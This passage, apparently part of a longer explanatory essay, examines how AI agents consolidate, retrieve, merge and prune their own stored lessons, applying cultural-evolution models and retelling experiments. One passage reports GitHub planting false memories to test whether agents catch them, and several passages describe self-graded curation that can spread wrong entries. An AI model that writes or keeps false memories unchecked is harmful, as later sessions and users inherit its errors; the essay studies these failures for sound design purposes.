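# Which lessons survive when an AI system edits its own memory

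## How an AI system edits its own stored lessons

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text in response to text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It reads a task, issues a command such as "open this file" or "run this program", reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or stops early. In most products the weights stay fixed while people use the agent, so nothing carries over from one session to the next unless the developer gives the agent somewhere else to save notes.

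A memory bank is the whole collection of notes that a system stores outside its model weights and reads back later, usually as text files or database records. An entry is one stored note, whether it holds a lesson, a rule, a fact or an instruction. This definition of memory excludes further training and the summary a model makes of a long conversation in order to continue the same task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a news report on the company's memory research.

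Increasingly, the agents also maintain the memory bank. They write, merge, correct and delete entries, often without a person reading the result, so it matters which entries last and whether they are correct.

### One entry's way through the loop

In an invented example, a coding agent changes the payment code of an online shop and runs the project's tests. Three fail. It runs them again, and a different three fail. After investigating, it finds that the tests run at the same time and overwrite each other's rows in a shared database. When it adds the flag `--serial`, which makes the tests run one after another, they all pass.

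The raw record of this attempt, including its actions, observations and outcome, is called a trajectory and may run to thousands of lines. When the session ends, the agent (or another model working in the background) reads the trajectory and writes an entry: "If tests in the payments module fail at random, run them with `--serial`; they share one database." This step is called consolidation: a language model turns trajectories or older entries into new, shorter entries. A grade usually helps decide whether the attempt is worth learning from. It can come from passing tests or from a developer accepting the change. If neither is available, the model may score its own work without access to the right answer, which is called a self-grade.

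A week later, a new session begins. The bank now holds four hundred entries, and the system copies a few dozen into the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts. If the note about the flag is among them, the agent uses it and saves half an hour. The new session produces its own trajectory and entry, such as "Parallel test runs are unreliable here." A clean-up step then merges this entry and the note about the flag into "Always run the tests with `--serial`." In spring, another clean-up deletes the merged entry because no session has used it for a month.

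Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the same loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

In the first line, the model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ chooses an action $a_t$ based on the current input $x_t$, its goals $g_t$, and what the reading operation $R$ retrieves from the memory bank $M_t$. In the second, the updating operation $U$ produces the next version of the bank from the current one, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward-like signal $r_t$. Because entries in the bank influence actions that then supply material for later entries, Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream."

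The bank receives new evidence only through $x_t$, $o_t$ and $r_t$. A clean-up that runs between tasks and uses only old text may have none of these.

### Where an entry can be lost or favoured

The note about the flag can be lost or gain prominence over other notes at four points in the loop: admission to the bank, retrieval from it, merging or rewriting, and deletion.

An agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, a difficulty that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes. The company's engineers had Claude models play Pokémon Red over thousands of steps. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, noted down battles, items and characters more or less indiscriminately. It produced 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one badge, as 杨 reports. Many of the files soon went out of date, and the model spent much of its later effort searching them. The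 newer Fable 5 kept plans, strategies and rules it had tested, in nine files, and won four badges. (Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026) counts ten files.) Fable 5 is a far stronger model in every respect, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra badges came from better notes, but it does show how widely two models can differ in what they store.

A stored entry can also fail to reach the model. Lorica describes a case from Continual-ARC, a benchmark that tests whether agents improve with experience. One agent framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it selected only six entries before receiving each task. The right rule was selected on just 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Size limits can also keep entries out. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code keeps notes on build commands and debugging but loads only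 the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of a session, so a note's position in the file can matter more than its content.

Merging is different because it can change an entry's meaning. The invented note applied only to random failures in the payments module. The merged version dropped both conditions, so an agent that follows it will run every test in the project slowly for no reason. Du describes a gradual form of this, "summarization drift", in which each round of compression discards rare details. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first summary but is gone by the third. That example is only an illustration, but the ARC-AGI Stream experiment directly measures the damage from rewriting.

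AI systems commonly delete stored lessons based on age or use. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot drops facts and preferences that go unused for 28 days, according to the VS Code documentation, though successful validation and use can reset the timer. That seems sensible for most notes about a busy codebase, but it would delete a correct note about the year-end accounts run long before the next year-end.

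Selection occurs when the system keeps, retrieves or copies some entries more than others. Transformation occurs when a model changes what an entry says while rewriting or merging it. A memory bank can fail because the system keeps the wrong entries or because it turns good entries into bad ones. These failures need different remedies, since stricter deletion won't stop a merge from garbling a sound lesson.

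### Keeping the record or keeping the lesson

One way to avoid transformation is to store trajectories unchanged. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another survey, describes a range of designs, from systems that simply append each raw observation to systems that extract reusable patterns. Raw trajectories are faithful but unwieldy. They are long, most of their content is irrelevant to the next task, and the useful part may only become visible across several of them. In an example from Du, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The lesson worth storing is the single line "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".

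That line and the note about the flag are both inferences, though. The trajectory shows that the tests passed with `--serial`, and the lesson adds that the shared database caused the trouble and that it will recur. A reader who still has the trajectory can check both claims against it, but without it must trust the lesson or run the experiment again. Du calls current consolidation methods "fragile and hard to validate."

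In the Pokémon research, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building, reread the note in later sessions, and kept making the same mistake. 杨 reports that an offline review then compared the note with the original session logs, found the error and rewrote the entry, and that Claude then got through that part of the game. Without the logs, the review would have had only the wrong note to work from.

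Lorica gives a contract-analysis example from the same research, in which several agents updated one shared table at the same time and ended up with only 41 of 57 required facts. A rebuilt version, with one page per contract and the terms quoted word for word, held all 57. The rebuild changed both the shared table and the wording, so the improvement may have come mostly from agents no longer overwriting each other's entries.

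### Self-edited memory in current products

Anthropic sells self-editing to developers as "dreaming", which it launched as a research preview in May 2026. According to the guide to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream is a batch job that takes an existing memory bank, which Anthropic calls a memory store, along with the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, and produces a reorganised store. Claude merges duplicates, adds new insights, and replaces stale or contradicted entries with "the latest value". Newer information is often better, but if the older entry was right and a later session got it wrong, this rule favours the error unless something in the transcripts exposes it.

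Developers can steer a dream with instructions, and the sample in Anthropic's guide asks Claude to focus on coding style and "ignore one-off debugging notes". The note about `--serial` could easily count as one of those. Claude would then drop it from the bank for being a debugging note, without judging whether it works.

Developers can review the changes dreaming makes to memory or let them take effect automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). By default, dreaming writes its result to a new store and leaves the old one untouched, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The technical reference for Anthropic's *Dreams* also lists an option to write the result into the existing store. Separately from dreaming, an audit log shows which agent and session a memory came from, and developers can roll back to earlier versions, as Anthropic's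 *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes.

OpenAI's *Memories* describes how its coding agent, Codex, also turns past conversations into local memory files in the background. There are separate settings for the model that extracts material from each conversation and the model that combines it. Codex skips sessions that are very short or still active, and it keeps supporting evidence from earlier conversations alongside the summaries. OpenAI advises users not to rely on these memories alone for rules that must always apply.

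According to GitHub (2026), Copilot stores each fact with citations to the lines of code that support it. An agent that later meets the fact has instructions to open those lines before relying on it. If the code contradicts the fact, the agent is encouraged to store a corrected version. If the citations hold and the fact is useful, the agent stores it again with a fresh timestamp. GitHub reports that it also considered an offline clean-up service but decided not to start with one because of its cost and complexity. Copilot's memory feature has been on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers since March 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

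In the version GitHub described in January, each new session received the most recent memories for the project. This favors entries that are already in use, because an entry in the prompt can get a new timestamp, which makes it more likely to appear in the next one. The citation check should stop many false entries from being renewed this way, but it can't help a true entry that has dropped out of the prompt, because no agent sees it.

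### Correct, useful and lasting

From here on, a correct entry is one that is true, or gives advice that works, under the conditions it states. An entry that leaves out its conditions can become incorrect when circumstances change. Suppose the shop's developers give every test its own database in March. The entry "If the tests share one database, run them with `--serial`" is still correct, though it no longer applies. "Always run the tests with `--serial`, or they will fail" was sound enough in February but is now false, even though no one has edited it.

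An accurate lesson isn't always useful. Much of what Sonnet 3.7 wrote down about its surroundings in Pokémon may have been accurate at the time, but it still hindered the model. A lesson can also help when part of it is false. An agent that wrongly blames the random failures on a faulty compiler, but still recommends `--serial`, will get its tests to pass. Du lists utility (whether memory improves results) and faithfulness (whether the recalled information is accurate and current) as separate design goals, and notes that they can conflict with other goals such as saving space.

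A stored entry can also outlast the facts that made it correct. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, while an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21. An agent that used the latest entry when entries conflicted also scored 0.21. The test reversed the facts completely, a more extreme change than occurs in most real projects, but it shows that a memory full of once-correct entries can be worse than none.

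### Two expectations

It is reasonable to expect curation to filter out errors, since a wrong entry causes failed commands, and a capable model that reviews those failures in later trajectories will fix the entry. There is decent evidence for this. GitHub planted false memories in code projects, citing irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that its agents caught the contradictions and corrected the entries in all its test cases. In trials with real users, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Newer models also seem to keep better notes. In a database task 杨 describes, Sonnet 4.6 left unverified guesses, while Opus 5 recorded rules it had checked.

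The planted errors were easy to catch, however, because a look at the cited lines could expose them. The lesson about the `--serial` flag is harder to verify. Checking the citations can confirm that the flag exists and that the tests share a database, but not that parallel runs fail often enough to justify slower serial ones. The acceptance rate measures the memory's overall effect on the agent, so it doesn't show which entries helped or which lasted.

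The other expectation is that curation tends to favour entries that meet the system's criteria for keeping them, whether or not they are correct. At each of the four points, the system applies criteria such as how recent an entry is, how often agents use it, whether it resembles its neighbours or whether it sounds like a general lesson. Few of the criteria test whether an entry is true. Researchers in cultural evolution have studied the same problem in human traditions, and they distinguish biases towards appealing content, majority beliefs and high-status sources. A memory bank adds self-propagation, where an entry makes later sessions more likely to copy it or write new entries making the same claim.

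Copilot's citation check favours accurate lessons, while its timestamps favour lessons already in use, so one system can select for both. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easily an agent can test the lesson. Overall task scores can't show this, because they can rise even as the memory bank fills with false entries that do little harm. Finding out would require independently establishing whether each entry is correct, then tracking it through repeated rounds of merging and pruning.

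## Models of cultural evolution applied to stored lessons

Researchers in cultural evolution have for decades had mathematics that can track entries through rounds of merging and pruning. They study how beliefs, skills and customs spread, change and disappear as people learn them from each other. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, trace the field's models to the 1970s and 1980s, when Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, among others, adapted the equations of population genetics. A modeller assumes a rule for how individuals learn, such as "copy the majority", and calculates what the population will believe many rounds later. In a memory bank, the entries are the population, and a round is one pass through the loop of sessions, consolidation and clean-up.

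### The Price equation

Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, offered geneticists "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general". The equation isn't specific to genes. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, remark that it would work for the hydrogen atoms in the Andromeda galaxy. For the correctness of a memory bank it becomes:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

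Here $z$ is 1 for a correct entry and 0 for a wrong one, so the average $\bar z$ is the share of the bank that is correct. $w$ is the number of copies of an entry that survive the round (0 if the system deletes the entry, 1 if it keeps it), and $\bar w$ is its average over all entries. $\Delta z$ is the change in an entry's correctness when a model rewrites it. It is −1 if a correct entry becomes wrong, +1 if a wrong entry becomes correct, and 0 otherwise.

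The covariance term measures selection. It is positive if correct entries leave more copies than wrong ones and negative if they leave fewer. The term containing $\Delta z$ measures transformation. It averages the effects of rewriting, and entries that didn't survive add nothing to it.

In a hypothetical bank of 100 entries, 70 are correct. Pruning keeps 60% of the correct entries and 80% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the correct ones contain more conditions and so match fewer searches. That leaves 42 correct and 24 wrong, and the correct share drops from 70% to 63.6%. A model then rewrites the remaining 66 entries and makes 10% of the correct ones wrong, or 4.2 on average. The correct share falls to 37.8 of 66, or 57.3%.

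In the equation, $\bar w$ is 0.66. The covariance is the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$, or 0.42 − 0.66 × 0.70 = −0.042. The rewriting term is 0.42 × (−0.1) = −0.042. Dividing both terms by 0.66 gives a loss of 6.4 percentage points each from selection and transformation. A developer who made the rewriting flawless would recover only half the loss. To hold the bank at 70% without changing the pruning rule, the model would have to repair 35% of the surviving wrong entries while spoiling only as many good ones as before.

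The balance depends on how many entries are correct at the start. If 95 of the 100 are correct, the same pruning causes a loss of only 1.6 points, while the same rewriting causes a loss of 9.3. Selection can only act on differences between entries, and a bank that is nearly all correct has few. Rewriting does not depend on such differences, a contrast that Acerbi and Mesoudi also draw for human culture. So the better a bank is, the more a developer should worry about careless rewriting compared with careless deletion.

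The counting is harder in real banks. When a clean-up merges two entries into one, each can count as half a parent, with $w = 1/2$. That works for small merges, but when a clean-up reads a hundred transcripts and reorganises the whole bank, it is unclear which old entries the new ones came from. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, raises the same problem for songs and stories, which can have so many sources that ancestry means little.

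New entries also need separate treatment, because this form of the equation covers only the descendants of old ones. If the agent in the example adds 34 new entries, 80% of them correct, the bank is back to 100 entries and 65% correct, and much of the damage to the older entries doesn't show in the overall percentage. Some of the new entries may also derive from older ones through self-propagation. Such an entry is in effect a copy and should add to the older entry's $w$, but identifying it requires a record of what was in the prompt when the agent wrote it.

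Nettle also stresses that the equation is a tautology. It splits a change that has already happened into components, but it does not predict the next round, when the covariance may be different. Predicting the next round requires a theory of why some entries leave more copies than others.

### Content and conformity

Under content bias, a learner compares the available options and prefers one for its own qualities, either because it works better or only because it is appealing. *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Henrich, 2001) gives the example of cooking oil, which spreads even through remote villages that no advertising reaches, because something about it attracts people. A model that prunes a memory bank could prefer an entry because it gives sound advice or because it is short and confidently worded.

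Conformity bias makes learners disproportionately likely to copy whatever is already common. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, illustrate this with a behaviour that 60% of a population follows. If each newcomer copies someone at random, 60% of the next generation will follow it. If newcomers lean towards the majority, the figure rises to, say, 65%.

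Henrich puts both biases into one formula. With $B$ for the strength of the content bias and $D$ for the strength of conformity, it is:

$$p' = p + p(1-p)\,[\,B + D(2p-1)\,]$$

Let $p$ be the share of entries about random test failures that recommend the `--serial` flag, which is the better lesson. The other entries claim that the failures mean nothing and recommend rerunning the tests until they pass. If $p'$ is the share after one round, the change due to conformity, $p'-p$, includes the factor $2p-1$. This factor is negative when $p$ is below one half and positive when it is above, so conformity reduces the better lesson's share while it is in the minority and increases it once it has a majority.

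With $B = 0.1$ and $D = 0.5$, there is a mild content bias toward the better lesson and a stronger conformity bias toward the majority. The bracket is then zero at $p = 0.4$. A better lesson that starts at 45% of the entries rises to 46.2% after one round and eventually takes over. One that starts at 35% falls to 33.9% and eventually disappears, even though the content bias always favors it. In general, the threshold is $\tfrac{1}{2} - B/2D$, and it disappears only if the content bias is at least as strong as the conformity bias.

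This is a problem for a memory bank because a new discovery usually starts as a single entry. If there are nine older entries on the same question, it starts at 10%, far below the threshold. Henrich notes that organisations promoting new practices sometimes pay early adopters until 20 to 30% of the population has joined, after which the practice spreads without help. A memory bank could similarly exempt a new entry from pruning and merging until agents have had a chance to test it.

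However, conformity is often sensible. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations in which people could copy others or learn from their surroundings, and natural selection acted on both tendencies. Strong conformity evolved under most conditions. The anthropologist John Tooby had suggested that conformity would be harmful in a changing world, since the majority would keep beliefs that were right before the change. In the simulations, it still evolved to nearly full strength when the environment had a 20% chance of switching in each generation, and it collapsed only when that chance rose above about 40%.

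However, the simulated people copied others only when their own evidence was unclear. They also relied less on copying of any kind as the environment became less stable. Copying made up 67% of learning when the chance of a switch was 2%, and 20% when the chance was 30%. A clean-up that works only from old text can't adjust in this way. After the online shop switches to separate test databases, there may still be a dozen older instructions to use `--serial` and only one new note that it is no longer necessary. A model that settles the conflict by counting entries will keep the outdated advice.

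### Prestige

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that natural selection favoured people who could identify and copy their most successful neighbours. The copiers then evolved a tendency to flatter and defer to those neighbours, because deference gave them more time near someone worth learning from. On this theory, prestige is the deference successful people receive in return for being good models to copy.

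In the simplest model, the chance that a learner picks a given source is proportional to that source's standing. If lesson A comes from sources with standing $v_A$ and its rival from sources with standing $v_B$, then:

$$p' = \frac{p\,v_A}{p\,v_A + (1-p)\,v_B}$$

Suppose lesson A makes up 30% of the entries, and the system gives the sources of lesson A three times the weight of the others. After one round, its share rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. If the weights stay the same, it reaches 79% after two rounds and 92% after three. This growth doesn't require a minimum starting share, so even if a highly ranked source contributes only one entry, its lesson can spread through a bank in which every other entry contradicts it.

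Whether that's good depends on why the source ranks highly. Henrich points out that people copied Michael Jordan's shaved head and would wear the same cologne, neither of which had much to do with basketball. A memory system can make the same mistake if it weights entries by the grade of the session that produced them. The session that got the shop's tests to pass might have stored two entries, one recommending `--serial` and one attributing the problem to a faulty compiler. Both would inherit the session's good grade, even though only one had anything to do with the tests passing.

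Prestige can also help a good minority lesson spread despite conformity. In a calculation by Henrich and Boyd, people with one belief are twice as successful as people with the other, and the more successful belief spreads readily even though learners follow the majority and often misread what others believe. Success in this calculation is a fact about the world, such as the number of tapirs a hunter has brought home, but a memory bank graded by the model itself has no such fact to rely on.

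### Estimating the biases from human behaviour

The speed at which new practices spread is one kind of evidence about whether people copy them or rely on their own trials. Henrich compares mathematical models with a large literature on innovations, including a classic study of hybrid corn in two Iowa farming communities. The corn took nine years to reach 20% of the farmers and only six more to reach 99%. If farmers had decided purely by weighing their own trials, adoption should have been fastest at the start, when the most people had yet to switch. Copying produces the S-shaped curve seen in Iowa, since a practice needs users before anyone can copy it, and conformity prolongs the slow start.

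A curve for a whole population is indirect evidence, because different processes can produce the same shape. *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (Fay, Tamariz and colleagues, 2014) fitted the biases to people's individual choices in an experiment. Groups of eight had to convey ideas such as "art gallery" or "soap opera" by drawing on a shared digital whiteboard, without using words. People played in pairs and changed partners until they had met everyone in their group. For "soap opera", one group began with four kinds of drawing: a bar of soap with a musical note, a television, a shower and a heart. By the fourth of seven pairings, everyone was drawing the soap, the note or both.

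Four groups and 16 ideas gave 64 such histories. For each one, Fay and colleagues tried 484 combinations of three settings: how far back people remembered, how strongly they favoured one particular drawing, and whether they preferred their partner's drawings or their own. Random copying was an adequate explanation for 28% of the histories. The other 72% showed significant evidence of some bias, which broke down as follows:

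| Bias with significant evidence | Share of the 64 histories |
|---|---|
| Content only | 23% |
| Partner or self only | 16% |
| Both | 14% |
| Some bias, but unclear which | 19% |

The study uses "conformity" for a preference for the partner's drawing, so it doesn't test whether people follow majorities. In most of the best-fitting settings, people instead kept their own drawing until they met a better one, and then switched. The 72% figure may also be somewhat high, because the method compares the best fit with a bias to the best fit without one, and only four of the 484 combinations had no bias. The biased models therefore had many more chances to fit well. The strict significance threshold, a likelihood ratio of 19, partly offsets this.

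The same approach should suit memory banks rather well, because logs can show exactly which entries a model had in its context and which it kept. With people, researchers usually have to guess what someone has seen.

### PRISM and stable memories

Mishra (2026), in *PRISM*, turns these ideas into a design. PRISM is a memory system for groups of AI agents, and it gives every entry a confidence score that grows or shrinks according to the entry's "fitness". Fitness is the share of an entry's recent retrievals after which the agent's response received a positive evaluation. The confidence $\kappa_i$ of entry $i$ then changes over time as follows:

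$$\frac{d\kappa_i}{dt} = \kappa_i(f_i - \bar f) - \lambda\kappa_i + \mu$$

An entry's confidence rises if its fitness $f_i$ is above the average $\bar f$, which is weighted by confidence. The constant $\lambda$ makes all confidence fade with time, and $\mu$ adds a little back to every entry so that none falls to zero. The part with $f_i - \bar f$ is the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection.

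The paper's main theorem is that the bank converges to an "Evolutionary Stable Memory Set", a set whose average fitness no outside entry could improve. The printed proof has a gap. Setting the equation to zero gives $\kappa_i = \mu/(\lambda + \bar f - f_i)$, so an entry with average fitness has confidence of exactly $\mu/\lambda$, and any entry with higher confidence must be fitter than average. The proof instead concludes that, once the system has settled, every entry with confidence above $\mu/\lambda$ has exactly average fitness. The system may well settle in practice, but this argument doesn't prove that it reaches the kind of set the theorem describes.

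Even with a sound proof, stability wouldn't imply truth. If an evaluator only checks whether the tests pass quickly, the false entry, which dismisses the failures as meaningless and recommends rerunning the tests, might get a positive evaluation 80% of the time. The correct entry about `--serial` might get one only 70% of the time, because serial runs sometimes exceed the time limit. Ignoring the small term $\mu$, the false entry's confidence relative to the correct one then grows by about 10% per unit of time and doubles in about seven units. Fading doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks both at the same rate. An entry that attributes the failures to a faulty compiler but still recommends `--serial` would have the same fitness as the correct one, so selection couldn't favor either one.

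An entry's fitness also depends on when the system retrieves it. A platitude retrieved during easy tasks will have a better record than a precise warning retrieved only when things are going badly. Mishra also acknowledges that there may be several stable sets of entries, and that a bank's starting point determines which one it reaches. Early entries could therefore matter a great deal.

PRISM's results suggest that this kind of selection is useful. Removing the replicator component lowered the score on LOCOMO, a test of questions about long conversations, from 88.1 to 85.2. On a problem of finding a short route through 100 cities, it lowered the rate of improvement from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop was larger on the route problem, where success is measured objectively by the route's length, so one would expect an entry's fitness to correspond most closely to the quality of its advice. Mishra doesn't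 report how many of the surviving entries were correct.

### Copied or reconstructed

In all three bias formulas, a lesson stays the same while its share of the population changes. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has long objected that culture rarely works like this. As Acerbi and Mesoudi explain his argument, nobody who retells Cinderella repeats the version they heard word for word. People rebuild the story from what they remember and what seems to make sense, and certain elements, such as the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, recur because they are easy to remember or reinvent. Sperber uses the term "cultural attractors" for the forms on which such retellings converge. Although each retelling is a poor copy, the tradition is stable because people tend to make the same changes.

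In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) go further and treat selection as a special case of attraction. In their view, a theory that starts from selection simplifies away the constructive part of transmission, which may be critical to understanding culture.

The objection applies with some force to memory banks. A model that consolidates entries reads them and writes new text, with no guarantee of a faithful copy. If its rewrites all drift towards the same few forms, such as a short rule beginning with "Always", then it matters less which entries the pruning kept. There is some sign of such drift in fiction. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) passed a story along a chain of 50 models, and the versions stayed close to one another from the 14th to the 41st. Retelling experiments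 test the effect more directly.

Henrich and Boyd replied to Sperber with a model of beliefs about the moon, which range from seeing it as a being with moods and intentions to seeing it as a big rock. Mixed views are possible but hard to keep straight, so anyone who learns one shifts it towards the nearer extreme. People are also slightly more likely to learn from those closer to the rock view. In the simulation, the pull towards the extremes was ten times as strong as this preference. It quickly sorted everyone into two groups, and the weaker preference then determined which group's view prevailed. Strong attraction had turned a continuous range of opinion into the distinct variants that selection models assume.

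Nicolas Claidière and Sperber answered that the model depends on two convenient assumptions: that nobody escapes an attractor, and that the view favoured by selection is itself an attractor. Acerbi and Mesoudi also find these assumptions questionable. Without the second assumption, people could most admire a mixed theory of the moon, yet the population would still end up at one of the extremes and the mixed theory would vanish.

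That second assumption is the troubling one for stored lessons, because the correct lesson is often the mixed one. "Run the payments tests with `--serial` while they share a database" lies between "always use `--serial`" and "never use it". If each rewrite drops the condition, the bank could fill up with unconditional versions even if the pruning rule favours the conditional one in every round.

Nettle simulates a similar conflict with 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the generation before. In one version, learners prefer teachers who sing simple songs and copy them accurately on average. In another, they choose teachers at random but forget some of the details. In a third, they prefer teachers who sing complex songs but forget enough that their own songs come out simpler. The average song becomes simpler in all three versions, and the curves look almost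 identical, even though selection favoured complexity throughout the third.

The Price equation has a separate term for each of the three processes. This answers the objection that a selection model must ignore reconstruction, but it doesn't settle how much each process matters. Nettle suspects that transformation often accounts for most of the change in human culture, and would rather drop the analogy with genes than keep amending it. *Price's equation made clear* describes the transmission term as covering everything that isn't a change in frequency, so a large value for that term shows that rewriting mattered but not why the model rewrote lessons as it did.

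For a memory bank, measurement can at least inform the dispute, because someone with the old text, the new text and a reliable judgement of each entry can calculate both terms. The answer still depends on the unit, as Acerbi and Mesoudi point out about stories and their parts. A merge that keeps the advice about `--serial` but drops its condition has transformed one entry if the unit is the whole entry, but has selected one claim and discarded another if the unit is the claim.

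### One model in several roles

Models of human cultural evolution assume a population of separate minds with different experiences and blind spots. In a memory bank, the same language model may write an entry, rewrite it later and judge whether to keep it, which weakens some of the human models' most reassuring results when they are applied to stored lessons.

In one of Henrich and Boyd's calculations, learners misjudge what any one person believes 20% of the time, but each learner looks at ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common. When all ten share the same belief, only about 2% of learners end up with the wrong one, because independent errors rarely affect most of the ten readings. A model that merges ten entries on one topic also has ten sources, but if it misunderstands a phrase that appears in all of them, it will probably do so all ten times, and the error rate stays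 near 20%. The entries themselves may not be independent either, if the agent wrote the last nine after reading the first.

Another result explains how skills can improve even though most people copy them badly. Everyone tries to imitate the most skilled person, most do worse, and a lucky few do better and become the next to imitate. Writing $\bar z$ now for the average skill, Henrich and Boyd derive:

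$$\Delta\bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, $\beta$ is how much copies differ from one another, and $N$ is the number of learners. Having more learners and more variety in their mistakes both help skill improve. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, skill improves once there are about 12 learners. If the learners are half as varied, so that $\alpha$ is six times $\beta$, it takes about 227. Many copies of one model, given the same instructions, probably resemble a large but uniform population. The formula suggests that adding more of them is a poor substitute for variety. The calculation also assumes that everyone can see who is most skilled, but a model grading its own work may misjudge which work is best.

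Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an experiment that separates some of these roles. Twelve agents, all using the same model, wrote strategies for a game in which one player can give up resources and a partner receives double the amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The process ran for ten generations. The model both wrote and copied strategies, but scores in the game determined which agents survived.

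Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became far more cooperative and finished with much higher scores than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. The rule for survival was the same for all three, so the gap must come from how the models played and what they wrote after reading the survivors' strategies. Runs of the same model also differed considerably, apparently because their first agents happened to write different strategies.

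## Retelling experiments: what language models keep and drop

In the content-bias formula, the constant $B$ measures how strongly learners favour a lesson because of what it says, but its value for a language model has to come from experiments. Psychologists have long used transmission chains, which work like the children's game of telephone, to study such preferences in people. One person reads a text and retells it, the next reads only that retelling and writes their own, and so on. The experimenter lists the details in the original and counts how many remain at each step.

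The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described retelling experiments in *Remembering* (1932). People read a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and passed it on from memory. The tale became shorter and more conventional, and its strangest details disappeared or turned into familiar ones.

In the version for language models, a fresh call to the model replaces each person and receives only an instruction and the previous text. The model has that text available as it writes, so it doesn't forget anything in the human sense. It loses information only by leaving it out or changing it. Much the same happens when a clean-up rewrites an entry whose trajectory is no longer available.

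### Three summaries by an early ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, reused texts from five experiments with people. They told the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise each story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary. The model then summarised its own summary, and summarised the result again, for a total of three steps. They ran five separate chains per experiment. Three steps is also the standard length for chains of people, according to *From Storytelling to Facebook*. In the experiment on threats, they instead asked the model to pass on statements about a product to a friend who might buy it.

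Each text mixed different kinds of information. The last column below gives the average gap in the share of details that survived, in percentage points.

| Survived better | Survived less well | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes (a wife cooks for her husband's boss) | Contradicts them (she goes out for drinks with friends first) | 6 |
| Negative (a passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold) | Positive (she gets moved to business class) | 12 |
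| Social (a student has an affair with a professor) | Non-social (the student wakes up late) | 32 |
| Threatening (a shoe strap can cause sprained ankles) | Merely negative or neutral (the fabric may smell) | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically odd (chin hairs turn into spiders) | Other material in two invented creation myths | 8 |

All five gaps are in the same direction as in people. The model also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. In the flight story, for instance, a man who takes an old woman's bag could be either helping her or stealing it.

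Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the match to the training data, since people wrote most of it and people prefer to retell this kind of material. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of human experiments, argues that if models trained on internet text have these biases, the biases probably operate in human culture outside the laboratory too. The match isn't perfect, because in the early steps of the original stereotype experiment people favoured the details that broke the stereotype, while from its first summary ChatGPT favoured the ones that fit the stereotype.

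Some of these gaps may reflect competent summarising. A good summary of a story about a student's affair with a professor will drop the weather before the affair, because the affair is central to the plot. *From Storytelling to Facebook* uses a cleaner design with human participants. Its two versions of a story are identical except for one detail, which is either attractive or neutral. If a model were tested this way and kept the attractive detail more often, its importance to the plot couldn't explain the difference.

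Even taken at face value, the biases aren't all bad for a memory bank. An agent may be better off with a note that parallel runs corrupt the payments data than with one that serial runs are slow, if the first note is true. None of the five experiments compared true information with false, so they show what this model tended to repeat but not whether those tendencies made its retellings less accurate.

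### Attractors over fifty retellings

Most of the change in those chains happened in the first summary, but Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that longer chains can be necessary. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts and used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran every combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

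Software measured four properties of each text. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate of how likely the text was to be rude or disrespectful, and positivity was a sentiment score from −1 to 1. Difficulty came from a formula based on sentence length and hard words, and length was the number of characters.

The aim was to find Sperber's cultural attractors. For each model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

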